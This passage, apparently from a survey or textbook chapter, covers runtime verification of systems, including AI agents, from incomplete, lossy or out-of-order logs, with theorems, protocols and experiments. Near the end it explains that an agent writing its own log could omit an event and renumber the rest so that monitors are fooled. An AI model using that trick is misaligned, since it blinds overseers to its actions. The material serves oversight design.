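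If many values are missing, the number of unknowns grows with the log. Often the monitor can combine them. If two missing loads between 0 and 10 affect later results only through their sum, one unknown between 0 and 20 can replace both. Kallwies and colleagues determine when such replacements keep memory constant without losing any conclusion that the full log would support:

- If all streams are Boolean, this is always possible. With m relevant variables there are at most 2ᵐ combinations of values, and m new Boolean unknowns are enough to describe them.
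- If all streams are real-valued and every equation is linear, it is also always possible. However many inputs are missing, m relevant variables depend on at most m independent combinations of them.
- If a specification mixes the two, so that it can also compare numbers, it is not possible in general.

Kallwies and colleagues' counterexample for the third case has an unknown input i between 0 and 1 at each step and two running totals, x := x + i and y := 2y + i. After n steps, the possible pairs (x, y) form a polygon with 2n edges. The exact shape can matter for later comparisons, so an exact monitor has to store more and more edges. They therefore also give an approximation that keeps only an upper and a lower bound for each new unknown. It uses constant memory and never gives a wrong verdict, but it may output "unknown" when the full log would be enough to reach a verdict.

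Assumptions can also relate successive values, for example that the load changes by at most ten percent per step. The monitor must then keep the values that a later constraint may refer to. If the assumptions refer back a fixed number of steps, this adds only a fixed amount of memory.

The symbolic monitor was most useful in tests when it could use such assumptions. One test used data from two real car trips and a specification of about 50 streams that checks nitrogen oxide emissions and whether the trip was a valid test drive. When Kallwies and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the samples with intervals of ±7 percent around the true value, both the symbolic monitor and the less exact interval method still reached the correct final verdict. When values were missing, neither method could reach a verdict without assumptions. If it could assume that quantities such as speed and altitude change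 little between samples, the symbolic monitor confirmed that the trip was valid with up to 4 percent of the inputs missing. It took 25 milliseconds per event on average, compared with 97 milliseconds in a second test on heartbeat data. There the interval method did not recover after even a short gap in the input, whereas the symbolic monitor gave precise results again.

The equations in these specifications refer only to the present and the past, so they cannot express a requirement that something eventually happens, with no deadline. For such requirements, the monitor needs the fairness conditions and belief sets described earlier.

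### The size of the belief set and errors in the model

NuRV can also compile a monitor into stand-alone code in advance. Each step is then fast, but the code needs one state for every reachable combination of belief sets. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the model, as in Leucker's construction.

The belief set grows when events are hidden and shrinks when the monitor observes new ones. One version of the timed experiment with 100 tasks hid two stretches of 20 events each. The response time rose steadily during each stretch and dropped at the next visible event. It averaged 25 microseconds and never exceeded 116. Even 5,000 hidden events in a row raised it to only 32 milliseconds.

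In an experiment with jobs that compete for two resources, going from two jobs to nine enlarged the model from 14 to 14,336 locations and raised the monitor's longest response time from 0.1 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds. The number of symbolic states in the belief set, each of which can stand for infinitely many clock values, rose only from 9 to 51, so most of the extra time seems to come from the size of the model. In the worst case, however, the number of symbolic states can grow exponentially with the number of observations, even if no event is hidden.

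As with the predictive monitors, a true or false verdict is reliable if the model is an over-approximation of the system. In the heater example, a small omission can break this condition. The model's rules, as printed, require the temperature to rise by at least 10 degrees per step during heating, unless it is already 100. The temperature cannot exceed 100, so a heater that is heating at 95 degrees has no possible next state.

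Suppose a working heater receives a command at 0 degrees and then produces the readings 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95. At 95, the monitor removes every state in which the heater is heating, because no fair path starts from those states. The remaining states all contain a fault, so the verdict is false. If the next reading is 100, the requirement's target temperature, the verdict changes to out-of-model, which reveals the mistake. But if another component had switched the heater off when the verdict became false, the temperature would have fallen as the model predicts for a faulty heater, and the log would have appeared to confirm the fault. Allowing a smaller final rise would correct the model.

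## Telling an event that did not happen from one that was not delivered

If a log contains a deletion but no approval, either nobody approved the deletion or the record of the approval never reached the monitor. The monitor can often tell these cases apart if a loss leaves a sign, such as a marker in the log, a jump in the sequence numbers or a missing status report. The sign shows which verdicts could depend on the lost event, though it does not recover the event itself. If nothing marks the loss, the monitor has to rely on requirements whose verdicts the loss cannot change. *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* by Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister studies such requirements.

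### Gaps with a marker

Some gaps are deliberate, because monitoring slows a program down. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) describes a technique that temporarily switches the monitor off so that it never exceeds its time budget. The trace then looks like *a b b c – b c*, where the dash stands for whatever happened while the monitor was off. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) lists other causes of gaps: networks lose messages, real-time systems drop monitoring work to meet deadlines, and web services suppress it to maintain quality of service.

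A marker limits the monitor's uncertainty to the marked gap. When the monitor reads the marker, it replaces its current state with a belief set, which contains every state it could have reached through the hidden events. It has a verdict once all of those states agree. For G ¬leak, a gap of unknown length does little harm, because the first visible leak after the gap still proves a violation. For F report, the first visible report still proves that the requirement holds. For (¬delete) W approve, a gap before any visible approval or deletion makes a verdict impossible, because the gap may hide an approval, a deletion or neither, and no later event can make the possible states agree.

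The monitor's verdict can therefore depend on what the marker records about the gap. If an overloaded recorder drops only file reads, the gap cannot contain an approval or a deletion, so it does not affect the verdict of the monitor for (¬delete) W approve. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* presents a method for constructing a monitor from a description of the possible losses. The monitor is complete, meaning that it raises no false alarms, and optimal for that description.

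Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, give an algorithm that checks in advance whether a monitor can handle an LTL formula soundly despite a temporary loss of events and, if so, constructs the monitor. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a construction of this type, in which χ denotes lost events and the monitor has a new state to handle them.

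Joshi's thesis *RitHM* (2015) includes the formula G(a → F b), "every a is eventually followed by b". No finite trace decides it, but a monitor can report provisionally whether an a still lacks a later b. After a gap, this is unknown until the next visible a or b, since an a always requires a later b and a b satisfies every earlier a. The monitor recovers from the gap because its report depends only on the most recent a or b, whereas the monitor for (¬delete) W approve must permanently record which event came first.

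Lost events sometimes turn up later, for example when a server restores a backup of its log. Joshi and colleagues call a monitor's verdicts monotonic if recovering the lost events would not change them. A definite verdict is monotonic if it holds whatever events were lost. Bartocci instead fills the gaps using a statistical model of the application, and a recovered event could overturn a verdict based on such a guess.

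### Logs that are incomplete or disagree

Sometimes only a single fact is in doubt, not a whole stretch of the run. For example, the agent's software may have logged an approval at step 3 while the approval server's log has none. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, consider a device like an aircraft's black box, which stores the values it observes but not exactly when they occurred. They give past-time formulas a third truth value at steps where the recording does not determine whether the formula is true or false. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs*, address conflicts between logs and cite Stephen Kleene, whose rules for a third truth value are standard.

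The symbol ? denotes the third value. Under Kleene's rules, "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and ? otherwise. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and ? otherwise. The negation of ? is ?. These rules extend to temporal operators, since O approve is an "or" over all steps so far.

Suppose the agent deletes a file at step 5, and the requirement is an approval at or before that step. If the disputed entry at step 3 is the only sign of an approval, the result is ?. If both logs also contain an approval at step 4, the result is true whatever happened at step 3. If both logs are complete up to step 5 and neither contains an approval, the result is false.

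A true or false result under these rules is final, because it holds however the open questions turn out. A ? can still become true or false when someone settles an open question. Like any method that judges the parts of a formula separately, the rules can also return ? when the answer is certain, as for "p or not p". A belief set avoids this problem but needs more memory.

Auditors often have to check logs that are still growing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns the rest as a residual policy to check later. The method can express the transmission-related clauses of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, the American rule on medical data. Some of these clauses depend on subjective concepts, which a longer log may not help to resolve.

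### Late and out-of-order events

In an earlier example, an approval and a deletion arrived in the wrong order, and the monitor permanently reported a violation although the agent had complied. Sequence numbers prevent this error. If the deletion arrives as event 2 and event 1 is missing, the monitor treats event 1 as a gap and outputs unknown. Once event 1 arrives, the verdict becomes true if that event is the approval and false if it is anything else.

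The monitor can give a final verdict before every gap closes, once every possible way of filling the remaining gaps leads to the same verdict. For example, if event 1 is an approval, event 2 is missing and event 3 is a deletion, the verdict is already true, because nothing in event 2 can change it. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu published a monitor for out-of-order streams in 2017, for temporal properties that may include deadlines. To check a deadline, the monitor also needs timestamps, because a sequence number gives only an event's position.

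Timestamps from different machines show which of two events came first only if the timestamps differ by more than the clocks could. Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Partially-Synchronous Distributed System*, assume a clock synchronisation algorithm that guarantees a maximum difference between clocks. If that maximum is two seconds, an approval stamped 10:00:05 and a deletion stamped 10:00:06 may have happened in either order. If the deletion is stamped 10:00:09 instead, the approval must have come first.

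A monitor outside a device has a similar problem even if it receives every message in order. In *What Packets May Come*, Bhargavan, Chandra and colleagues place a monitor on the network next to a computer that buffers incoming and outgoing packets. If the monitor sees packets a and b go in and packet d come out, it cannot determine whether the computer produced d before or after reading a or b, or whether a full buffer dropped b.

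The buffer sizes limit the possible explanations of the record. Leaving losses aside, suppose the input buffer holds m packets, the output buffer holds n, and the computer never reads more than c packets without sending one. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that the monitor can then ignore the output buffer if it assumes an input buffer of size m + c·n. If m, n and c are all 2, the assumed buffer holds six packets. This simplified model is an over-approximation, so if it allows no explanation of the record, the computer has definitely violated its specification. If the specification is unrestricted, however, searching for an explanation may take unlimited time and memory.

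### The order a concurrent program must preserve

Events can also arrive in the wrong order inside a single program. Suppose one thread executes an approval, but before it notifies the monitor, the processor switches to a second thread, which deletes a file and reports the deletion. The monitor receives *delete, approve*. A lock around each action and its notification would prevent this, but actions that could have run in parallel would have to take turns. The lock would also hide the fact that nothing in the program forced the approval to come first, so the verdict may change from one run to the next.

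Soueidi and Falcone (2024), in *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring*, record a partial order, which orders some pairs of events but not others. A trace is sound if it contains only events and orderings from the real execution. It is faithful if it contains all of the execution's orderings between the trace's events. Their tool, FACTS, determines the orderings with vector clocks. Each thread keeps a counter for every thread and updates its counters when it receives a lock or a signal from another, so comparing two events' counters shows whether one had to come before the other.

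Most monitors accept only a sequence, so someone must first choose an order for any unordered events. The choice is harmless if the order makes no difference to the monitor. Soueidi and Falcone check this by testing, for each pair of event types, whether both orders lead to the same state from any given state of the monitor. In the monitor for (¬delete) W approve, *approve, delete* leads to true and *delete, approve* leads to false, so the trace must record the order of these two events, but it need not record the order of *plan* and *approve*.

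A requirement is monitorable with a given trace if it is monitorable in the classical sense, the trace is sound, and the trace orders every pair of actions whose order the monitor depends on. The trace need not be fully faithful. If a needed ordering is absent, FACTS warns the user. The tool may have failed to record a synchronisation action, or the program may have run the two actions concurrently. If they were concurrent, Soueidi and Falcone hold that a sound monitor should report a violation of a requirement such as "no grant before a request", because the request did not come first. A monitor that receives the two events in an arbitrary order may miss the violation.

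### Incidents that more evidence cannot undo

The methods so far start from a record with known gaps. When evidence comes from several machines, a monitor must first establish whether its record has a gap at all, because a machine that does nothing leaves the same empty record as one whose messages are blocked. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study this problem for a set of nodes, such as robots or servers, that report to one verifier. An adversary may delay, reorder or drop any message and may cut off any node. The adversary cannot forge or alter events, and the nodes report honestly, so every event the verifier holds really occurred.

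They concentrate on incidents that a finite set of events can prove. A condition is *monotone-witness* if there is a collection of finite witness sets such that the condition holds exactly when the trace contains all the events of at least one of them. For example:

- two agents each publish one half of a password;
- at least three agents probe the same server within ten minutes;
- the payments of all agents together exceed a budget;
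- several agents carry out the steps of an attack in a particular order.

More events cannot undo such an incident, so the verifier can report it as soon as one witness set is complete. A deletion without an earlier approval is not monotone-witness, because an approval that arrives late would clear the agent. The verifier therefore needs evidence that no approval occurred. Kekatos and colleagues solve the same problem for duties such as "some robot must observe each sector" by having nodes report how many events they have emitted up to a given time. Reports from all nodes that could have observed the sector then prove that none of them did.

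The opposite verdict, that no incident has occurred, always depends on the record being complete. A *silent false all-clear* occurs when the monitor outputs "no violation" and labels its evidence complete, although the full trace contains the incident. Kekatos and colleagues consider this worse than a missed detection because a reader cannot distinguish it from a genuine all-clear. Their monitor therefore attaches to each verdict a second value describing how much of the evidence it can account for. If the monitor cannot fully account for the events of every relevant node, it outputs "unknown" instead of "no violation".

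### Why a monitor must sometimes abstain

Such a monitor would ideally have three properties. It is *sound* if it never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not occur. It is *decisive* if it never outputs "unknown". It is *available* if it always answers by a fixed deadline. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no monitor has all three for a monotone-witness condition whose evidence comes from at least two nodes.

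Take a witness set W that contains no smaller witness set, and let w be one of its events, emitted by node a. Consider two runs:

1. The nodes emit exactly the events in W, so the incident occurs. The adversary drops the message that carries w.
2. The nodes do the same, except that a never emits w. The remaining events contain no witness set, so there is no incident.

The verifier receives the same events in both runs, W without w, and nothing more ever arrives, so it must give the same answer in both by the deadline. Answering "no violation" would silently miss the violation in the first run, and answering "violation" would raise a false alarm in the second. A sound monitor that meets its deadline must therefore output "unknown" in both runs, even though nothing went wrong in the second.

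The argument does not use the second node. The theorem requires two nodes because a local monitor on a single node could reach a verdict without sending anything. Having the nodes also send regular status reports does not help against the adversary, which can block a's reports in both runs. If nobody blocks the reports, the verifier can use them to rule out the first run.

Kekatos and colleagues give two other ways to tell these cases apart. If messages have a maximum delay, silence beyond that delay is evidence that the event did not happen. If there is no deadline, the monitor can wait, but this only helps if the message is delayed. If the adversary has dropped the message, the two runs will always look the same to the monitor.

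In the classical theory, the verdict "unknown" means that the outcome depends on how the run continues. Here it can also mean that the verifier does not fully know what has already happened, because relevant events may be missing. Distributed monitors can need additional verdicts because they may disagree with each other. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues study groups of monitors that may crash, and report that such a group can monitor a condition consistently only if each monitor has enough verdicts to choose from. In the trilemma, by contrast, a single verifier lacks evidence.

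### Sequence numbers, silence and status reports

If each node numbers its events in order, receiving event 7 without event 6 proves that event 6 occurred, because the node can emit 7 only after 6. The gap does not show whether event 6 is lost or late. A verifier also cannot use this method to detect that a node's last event before it stops sending events is missing, because no later number reveals the gap.

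Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the verifier expects a report every ten seconds and a message takes at most two seconds to arrive. If no report has arrived after twelve seconds, the node or its connection has failed. Without a known maximum delay, the report may just be slow, and any timeout may raise the alarm too early. If delays eventually settle below some bound, a timeout can become reliable, but a verifier with a deadline cannot determine whether that has happened yet. Detecting crashed nodes would not be enough either, since the adversary can block a working node.

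The smallest useful report contains the current time and the number of the latest event the node has emitted. Because a node's timestamps never decrease, the verifier has all of the node's events up to that time once it holds every event up to that number. An idle node sends the same event number again with a new time, so the verifier can tell an idle node from one whose messages have not arrived. In the following invented example with three agents, agent C's previous report, at time 48, gave 4 as the number of its latest event.

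| Agent | Latest report | Events received | Complete up to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | time 60, event 8 | 1–8 | 60 |
| B | time 55, event 3 | 1–3 | 55 |
| C | time 58, event 5 | 1–4 | 48 |

The record of all three agents is complete up to time 48. Kekatos and colleagues call this time the evidence frontier. The verifier can correctly report that no incident occurred up to time 48. Once C's event 5 arrives, the frontier moves to 55. An all-clear stamped with the frontier time is correct even if an agent has just fallen silent and the timeout has not expired. If the adversary keeps blocking C, the frontier stops advancing and the all-clear becomes more and more out of date, so a reader who ignores the stamp can be misled.

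One message per node and window of time is also the minimum. If a node sends nothing about a window, the verifier cannot tell whether the node emitted the missing part of a witness set during it, so it must not declare the window clear. This minimum does not depend on the number of events, because one report can account for a thousand of them. The operator can choose longer windows to reduce the number of messages, but then waits longer for each all-clear.

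### Experiments with a robot swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested these mechanisms on the monitors of a simulated surveillance swarm, in which a language model plans missions for four platforms. The platforms send their events to a coordinator, which forwards them to the verifier. The monitors check three swarm-wide rules: the platforms must not jointly collect a prohibited package of intelligence, their total emissions must stay within a budget, and none may enter a sensitive zone before authorisation. The third rule, as worded, does not fit the monotone-witness definition, because a lost authorisation would make a permitted entry look like a violation. A sound monitor for this rule would also need evidence that no authorisation occurred.

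The main comparison used three runs, which together contained nine incidents. The first run had no faults, one crucial event was lost in the second, and jamming cut off one platform in the third.

| Monitor | Silent false all-clears |
|---|---|
| separate checks on each platform | 9 |
| central monitor that ignores missing evidence | 3 |
| full protocol | 0 |
| full protocol without gap detection | 1, after the lost event |
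| full protocol without the verifier's clock | 2, after the jamming |

The result in the first row was inevitable, because each incident involves several platforms and no local check sees all of it. The last two rows show that each mechanism covers one type of fault and neither can replace the other. The clock has to run at the verifier, because an adversary who silences a node also silences any clock signal it sends.

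A second experiment varied what the nodes send. It used the rule about prohibited packages, with an average of four events per node per window. An event counted as 96 bytes and a status report as 24. The columns for all-clears and unknown verdicts count scored ticks, the moments when the monitor had to answer.

| Nodes send | Bytes per node and window | Silent false all-clears | Unknown | Incident detected |
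|---|---|---|---|---|
| all events and reports | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 | yes |
| half the events and reports | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | never |
| a quarter of the events and reports | 108 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | never |
| reports only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | never |
| all events, no reports | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 | yes |
| nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 | never |

Leaving out the reports saves less than seven percent of the traffic and causes 25 silent false all-clears. At sixteen events per node and window, the reports accounted for less than two percent of the traffic. Only a report could expose either fault in this experiment, because the lost event was the node's last and the jammed node sent nothing. Leaving out events is safe but makes the monitor useless here, because it then outputs unknown at every tick. Even with all events and reports, the monitor abstained at more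 than a third of the ticks, in a test where two of the three runs contained a fault.

### Departing nodes and destroyed coordinators

The verifier also needs information about which nodes exist. Suppose it receives nothing from the robot assigned to a sector. If the robot left the swarm and no other robot took over the sector, the swarm violated its duty to observe that sector. If the robot observed the sector and an adversary then cut the robot off, the swarm complied. Even a perfect test of which robots the verifier can reach would not distinguish these cases, because the robot is unreachable in both.

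An experiment ran six missions. In three a robot left, and in three an adversary cut a robot's connection. A verifier that treated lasting silence as departure gave 24 silent false all-clears. One that treated the robot as still a member gave none, but it left the question open at 27 ticks when a departure had already settled it. When robots announced their arrivals and departures as numbered events, the verifier decided all 24 scored ticks after a departure correctly and still output unknown when an adversary had cut a robot off.

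A coordinator can fail too, and events it has not yet forwarded may be lost. If the coordinator assigns the sequence numbers, its successor starts a new series, so no gap appears. Kekatos and colleagues destroyed the coordinator at six different times. With numbers from the coordinator, all six runs produced silent false all-clears, lasting up to 22 ticks. Numbers from the nodes themselves shortened this to 7 ticks, the time until the affected node's next report. This result contradicted an earlier version of the theory, which had treated numbers from the nodes as sufficient. Only limiting each all-clear to the evidence frontier removed the errors completely, but verdicts then lagged 4.3 ticks behind on average.

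The monitor can recover lost events only if the nodes still have copies. If a node deletes an event as soon as the coordinator acknowledges it, the node cannot resend it, and the verifier did not reach a definite verdict on the affected period in any of the six runs. If the node keeps the event until the verifier acknowledges it, the node can resend it, and the verifier reached a definite verdict in all six.

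A proof rules out silent false all-clears under the full protocol, so the experiments mainly confirm that the implementation matches the theory under a few chosen faults. The swarm was small, and tests of up to 1,000 nodes used synthetic traces. The three newer experiments simulated the network, though the one with destroyed coordinators was also repeated over live message servers, with a similar result. The reference verdicts came from essentially the same monitoring code run on the complete trace, so a mistake in a rule would have gone unnoticed.

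The most important limit for AI agents is the assumption that nodes are honest. An agent that writes its own log could omit an event and number the rest consecutively, and every status report would then match the false record. Kekatos and colleagues note that detecting such an omission requires an independent witness that also recorded the event. The proof therefore applies to events logged by a tool server or other software that the agent cannot alter. A later section discusses which events such software should record.

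### A related system for edge devices

The swarm protocol builds on RV-Fabric, which Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026) present in *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure*. RV-Fabric monitors small networked devices, such as sensors in a water plant, which send their events through gateways to a central monitor. Its verdicts carry a similar label for the completeness of the evidence, and a central clock sends a signal once per second. Without that signal, the monitor would advance only when an event arrives, so a rule such as "raise an alarm if a device has been silent for five seconds" would fail when all devices fall silent.

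Events are ordered by the gateway's timestamps rather than the device's. In a test with devices that reported false times, sorting 1,200 entries by device time left 76 out of order, while sorting by gateway time left none. The gateways' clocks must still roughly agree. One rule matches when two gateways report the same type of attack within 30 seconds. It worked when the clocks of two real machines differed by up to about 20 seconds and failed when they differed by 34.

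The main experiment injected seven incidents together with crashes, reordering, silence and overload. RV-Fabric detected all seven. A simple design in which all monitors read one shared log file missed six and gave a false all-clear each time. But this baseline was weak, because it could not express two of the rules and lacked the clock signal for a third. Only three of its six misses came from lost or reordered events.

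When tests removed reliable delivery, correct ordering or overload control one at a time, the system missed one incident in each test but reported "unknown". Without the clock signal, it missed two and reported both as "clear", because it also uses that signal to recognise that evidence has stopped arriving.

RV-Fabric guarantees less than the swarm protocol. Its all-clear covers only events that the protected part of the system has accepted, so an event lost between a device and the first server goes undetected. The gateway also assigns the sequence numbers. This is sufficient if a crashed gateway restarts with its stored events intact, but if someone destroys the gateway, the numbers that would have revealed the loss are lost too. The swarm protocol avoids this problem by numbering events at the nodes, which requires no additional messages. Neither system detects a gateway or node that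 keeps sending plausible reports while withholding events. Kekatos and colleagues suggest linking each event cryptographically to the one before it, which would make later deletions detectable but would not reveal an event that the node never recorded.

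## How much knowledge makes up for an incomplete record

An assumption about the system removes behaviours from the set a monitor must consider, and a defective record adds some. To determine how much knowledge offsets a given defect, we need a definition of monitorability that accounts for both.

Let A be the assumption and R the observation relation, which links a finite run u to every record r that the monitor may hold after u. A behaviour is compatible with r if it belongs to A and has a prefix u that R links to r. The verdict on r follows the same rule as for monitors with belief sets. It is out-of-model if no behaviour is compatible with r. Otherwise it is true if all compatible behaviours satisfy P, false if none do, and unknown if only some do.

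If A contains the actual run and R allows for what the channel did to it, then the actual run is compatible with r, so any true or false verdict the monitor gives is correct. No monitor can give a definite verdict on more records without risking error. If one behaviour compatible with r satisfies P and another violates it, both could have produced r, so either definite verdict would be wrong for one of them.

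### Verdicts as knowledge

Bollig states this criterion in epistemic logic, which adds an operator K to LTL to express what an observer knows. K φ holds at a point of a run if φ holds at that point of every run of the system that would have given the observer the same record. The verdict is true if the observer knows the run satisfies P, and false if the observer knows it does not.

Some laws of this logic apply directly to monitors. Whatever the observer knows is true, provided that the model includes the actual run. The observer also knows whether it knows something, so a monitor can always determine when "unknown" is the right output. The observer never loses knowledge about the run as a whole, so definite verdicts are permanent. The proof uses the fact that two runs with the same record now also had the same record earlier. If the channel reorders events, R must therefore allow for events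 in transit. For example, if only *delete* has arrived, R must include the possibility that an earlier *approve* is still on its way.

One observer can also know about another's knowledge. In one of Bollig's examples, an observer cannot tell whether a hidden fact holds, but knows that a second observer has received a signal that settles it. Similarly, a monitor that may have missed an approval can know that the approval server's log would show whether it was given. Reasoning about nested knowledge takes a lot of computation, because each level requires sets of the previous level's states. A single monitor's verdict on an LTL formula needs only one level, the belief sets that Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta also use in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*.

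In Bollig's notes, each run produces exactly one record, but a lossy channel can produce many different records from the same run. We can cover such channels by treating the system and the channel as one larger system in which each step carries a hidden mark, *lost* or *delivered*, and the monitor sees only delivered events. "The channel never loses two successive events" then becomes an ordinary temporal assumption, G(lost → X ¬lost). We can therefore use Bollig's algorithms to decide whether an LTL requirement is monitorable for a given finite-state system and finite-state channel.

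### One criterion, different demands

Four notions from earlier sections use this criterion. So does immunity, which Kauffman and colleagues define for mutated traces, in which the channel has lost, corrupted, repeated or reordered events. The five notions differ in the behaviours and records they allow, and in when they demand a verdict.

| Notion | Possible behaviours | Record | When a verdict must come |
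|---|---|---|---|
| Classical monitorability | all traces | every event | after any record, some continuation must lead to one |
| Monitorability under A | the traces in A | every event | the same |
| Diagnosability | the plant's runs | observable events | within n steps of every fault |
| Predictability | the plant's runs | observable events | before every fault |
| Immunity | all traces | any mutated version of the trace | whenever the complete record would give one |

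For diagnosis, the question is whether a fault has occurred, and the twin-plant test searches for two runs that share a record but disagree about this. Immunity, as Kauffman and colleagues define it, requires that the original and the mutated trace always have the same verdict. G ¬leak is not immune to loss, because the channel may lose the only leak. Its verdict false is still trustworthy, which means that whenever the monitor reaches it on the received trace, it also holds for the original one. If the channel only loses events, a leak that arrives must have happened. (Ferguson and colleagues have operators for mutations and for what a prefix determines in their logic EDMon.)

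### An approval over a lossy channel

The following example, which is not a published result, uses the requirement (¬delete) W approve to illustrate how knowledge of the system combines with knowledge of the channel.

Suppose the channel keeps events in order but may lose some without leaving a gap, and the monitor knows nothing about the agent. Then any record r could come from a run in which the agent performed either *approve* or *delete*, followed by the events in r, and the channel lost only the first event. The run with *approve* complies and the run with *delete* violates the requirement, so the verdict is unknown for every record, even one from which nothing is missing. A guarantee that the channel loses at most one event per session would not help, because each of these runs loses only one.

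Now suppose that the tool server logs one kind of receipt immediately after every approval, another kind immediately after every deletion, and neither at any other time. Suppose also that the channel never loses two events in a row. Then at least one of each action and its receipt always arrives, and either one shows that the action occurred.

- If *delete* arrives with no earlier sign of approval, no approval came before it, so the verdict is false.
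- If *approve* arrives with no earlier sign of deletion, no deletion came before it, so the verdict is true.
- If the channel loses the action, its receipt leads to the same verdict.

The first sign to arrive therefore always decides the verdict, at most one event later than a complete record would.

The assumption about receipts says that every approval produces one, so the absence of any sign shows that there was no approval. It also rules out a receipt without an approval, which lets a receipt replace a lost *approve*. If receipts could occur without an approval, the verdicts in the first two cases would still be correct, but the monitor would miss some verdicts when only the receipt arrives.

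The monitor relies on receipts for approvals to reach the verdict false and on receipts for deletions to reach the verdict true. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms should therefore protect the record of approvals, even though the alarms are about deletions. With receipts for approvals only, every alarm is justified, but the monitor can miss a violation if the channel loses the deletion.

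Kauffman and colleagues show that a property is immune to any number of mutations if and only if it is immune to one, and that the same holds for trustworthy verdicts. If we assume that every approval has a receipt, however, the number of losses matters, because one loss is harmless but two in a row can hide an approval completely. Without such an assumption, we can break several losses into single steps and apply the result for one loss to each intermediate trace. With it, this argument can fail because an intermediate trace may contain an approval without its receipt, which the assumption excludes.

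### Longer bursts of losses

If the channel can lose up to k events in a row, k + 1 successive signs of each action are enough, such as the action itself and k receipts. With only k signs, the channel could lose a deletion together with all its receipts. A record that begins with an approval would then leave the verdict unknown even if nothing had been lost, because a lost deletion might have come first.

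The signs must be successive because this guarantee limits only how many events the channel can lose in a row. If the server logs another event between *approve* and its receipt, a channel that never loses two successive events can still lose both signs and deliver the event between them.

Some channels recover for a while after each burst. Suppose a burst loses at most k events and at least g events arrive between any two bursts. Two signs are enough if the second comes d events after the first, with k ≤ d ≤ g, because one burst is too short to lose both and two bursts are too far apart to lose one each. If bursts lose up to 5 events and at least 20 arrive between them, one receipt 5 to 20 events later can replace five immediate ones. However, the opposite action must not occur before that receipt, so the server would have to delay deletions for a while after each approval.

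The monitor needs no guarantee about bursts if the record shows how many events are missing from each gap. A gap must contain at least two events to hide both an approval and its receipt. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* covers such records and gives an example in which a program must not read the next element of a collection after updating the collection. Suppose the record shows the creation of an iterator, a gap of two events, an update and then a read. Each missing event was either an update or a read, so there are four possible original sequences, and all four violate the requirement because the recorded read follows the recorded update. If the gaps had hidden every update, some possible sequences would comply and the verdict would be unknown.

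### When the channel may lose anything

The visible update and read prove a violation whatever else is missing. With unlimited loss, only verdicts of this kind are possible, because an event missing from the record may still have happened. A record r is then compatible with every run in A that contains the events of r in the same order, with any other events before, between or after them. The verdict is false exactly if some run in A contains these events and every such run violates P. Receipts do not help, because the channel can lose an action together with all its receipts.

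A single event can still prove a violation or compliance if every run that A allows and that contains the event has that outcome. The script that removes old records, from the section on program models, contains several such events. Its urgent jobs go through *lock*, *backup* and *detach* to *delete*, while its normal jobs go through *ask* and reach *delete* only after *approve*. Suppose the monitor knows the control-flow graph and receives only one event from the entire run.

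| Event received | Verdict with the control-flow graph | Verdict with the exact model |
|---|---|---|
| *lock*, *backup* or *detach* | false | false |
| *ask*, *approve* or *refuse* | true | true |
| *urgent* | unknown | false |
| *normal* | unknown | true |
| *plan*, *test*, *delete* or *ended* | unknown | unknown |

The deletion alone doesn't prove the violation, because the script also deletes records after an approval. But in this script a backup always leads to an unapproved deletion, so seeing a backup is enough to prove the violation, even though making a backup is harmless.

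If a program lacks such events, an engineer can add one. For example, the tool server could check each deletion against the approvals it has received and log *unapproved-delete* if none matches. If that event arrives, it proves the violation. Other events may prove nothing, even if the monitor waits forever. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) points out that when messages are lost, a monitor may only ever learn about a finite part of an infinite run.

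### What each kind of knowledge can replace

The following table shows when the monitor for (¬delete) W approve reaches a verdict.

| Knowledge of the system | Complete record | Never two successive losses | Unlimited loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | at the first *approve* or *delete* | never | never |
| receipts | at the first *approve* or *delete* | at most one event later | never |
| the script's control-flow graph | at *lock* or *ask* | at most one event later | only if *lock*, *backup*, *detach*, *ask*, *approve* or *refuse* arrives |

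Knowledge of the channel can at best restore the verdicts that a complete record would give. Whatever the channel, the record is compatible with every continuation that A allows of the actual prefix, so if some of these continuations satisfy P and others violate it, the verdict is unknown. For example, if nothing is known about the system, no improvement to the channel helps with GF heartbeat, because the uncertainty is about the future. An engineer should therefore check whether a complete log would settle the question before trying to improve the channel.

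Knowledge of the system helps a monitor reason about both future events and past events missing from the record. In the extreme case where every behaviour in A satisfies P, the verdict is true without any record. In the timed example from *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, the assumption made up for an event that the monitor could never observe.

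However, if the channel may lose every event, knowledge of the system cannot guarantee a verdict. The record of any run may then stay empty, and an empty record is compatible with every behaviour in A, so its verdict is unknown unless A alone determines whether P holds. P may still be monitorable, but diagnosability also requires a guarantee that some events will arrive.

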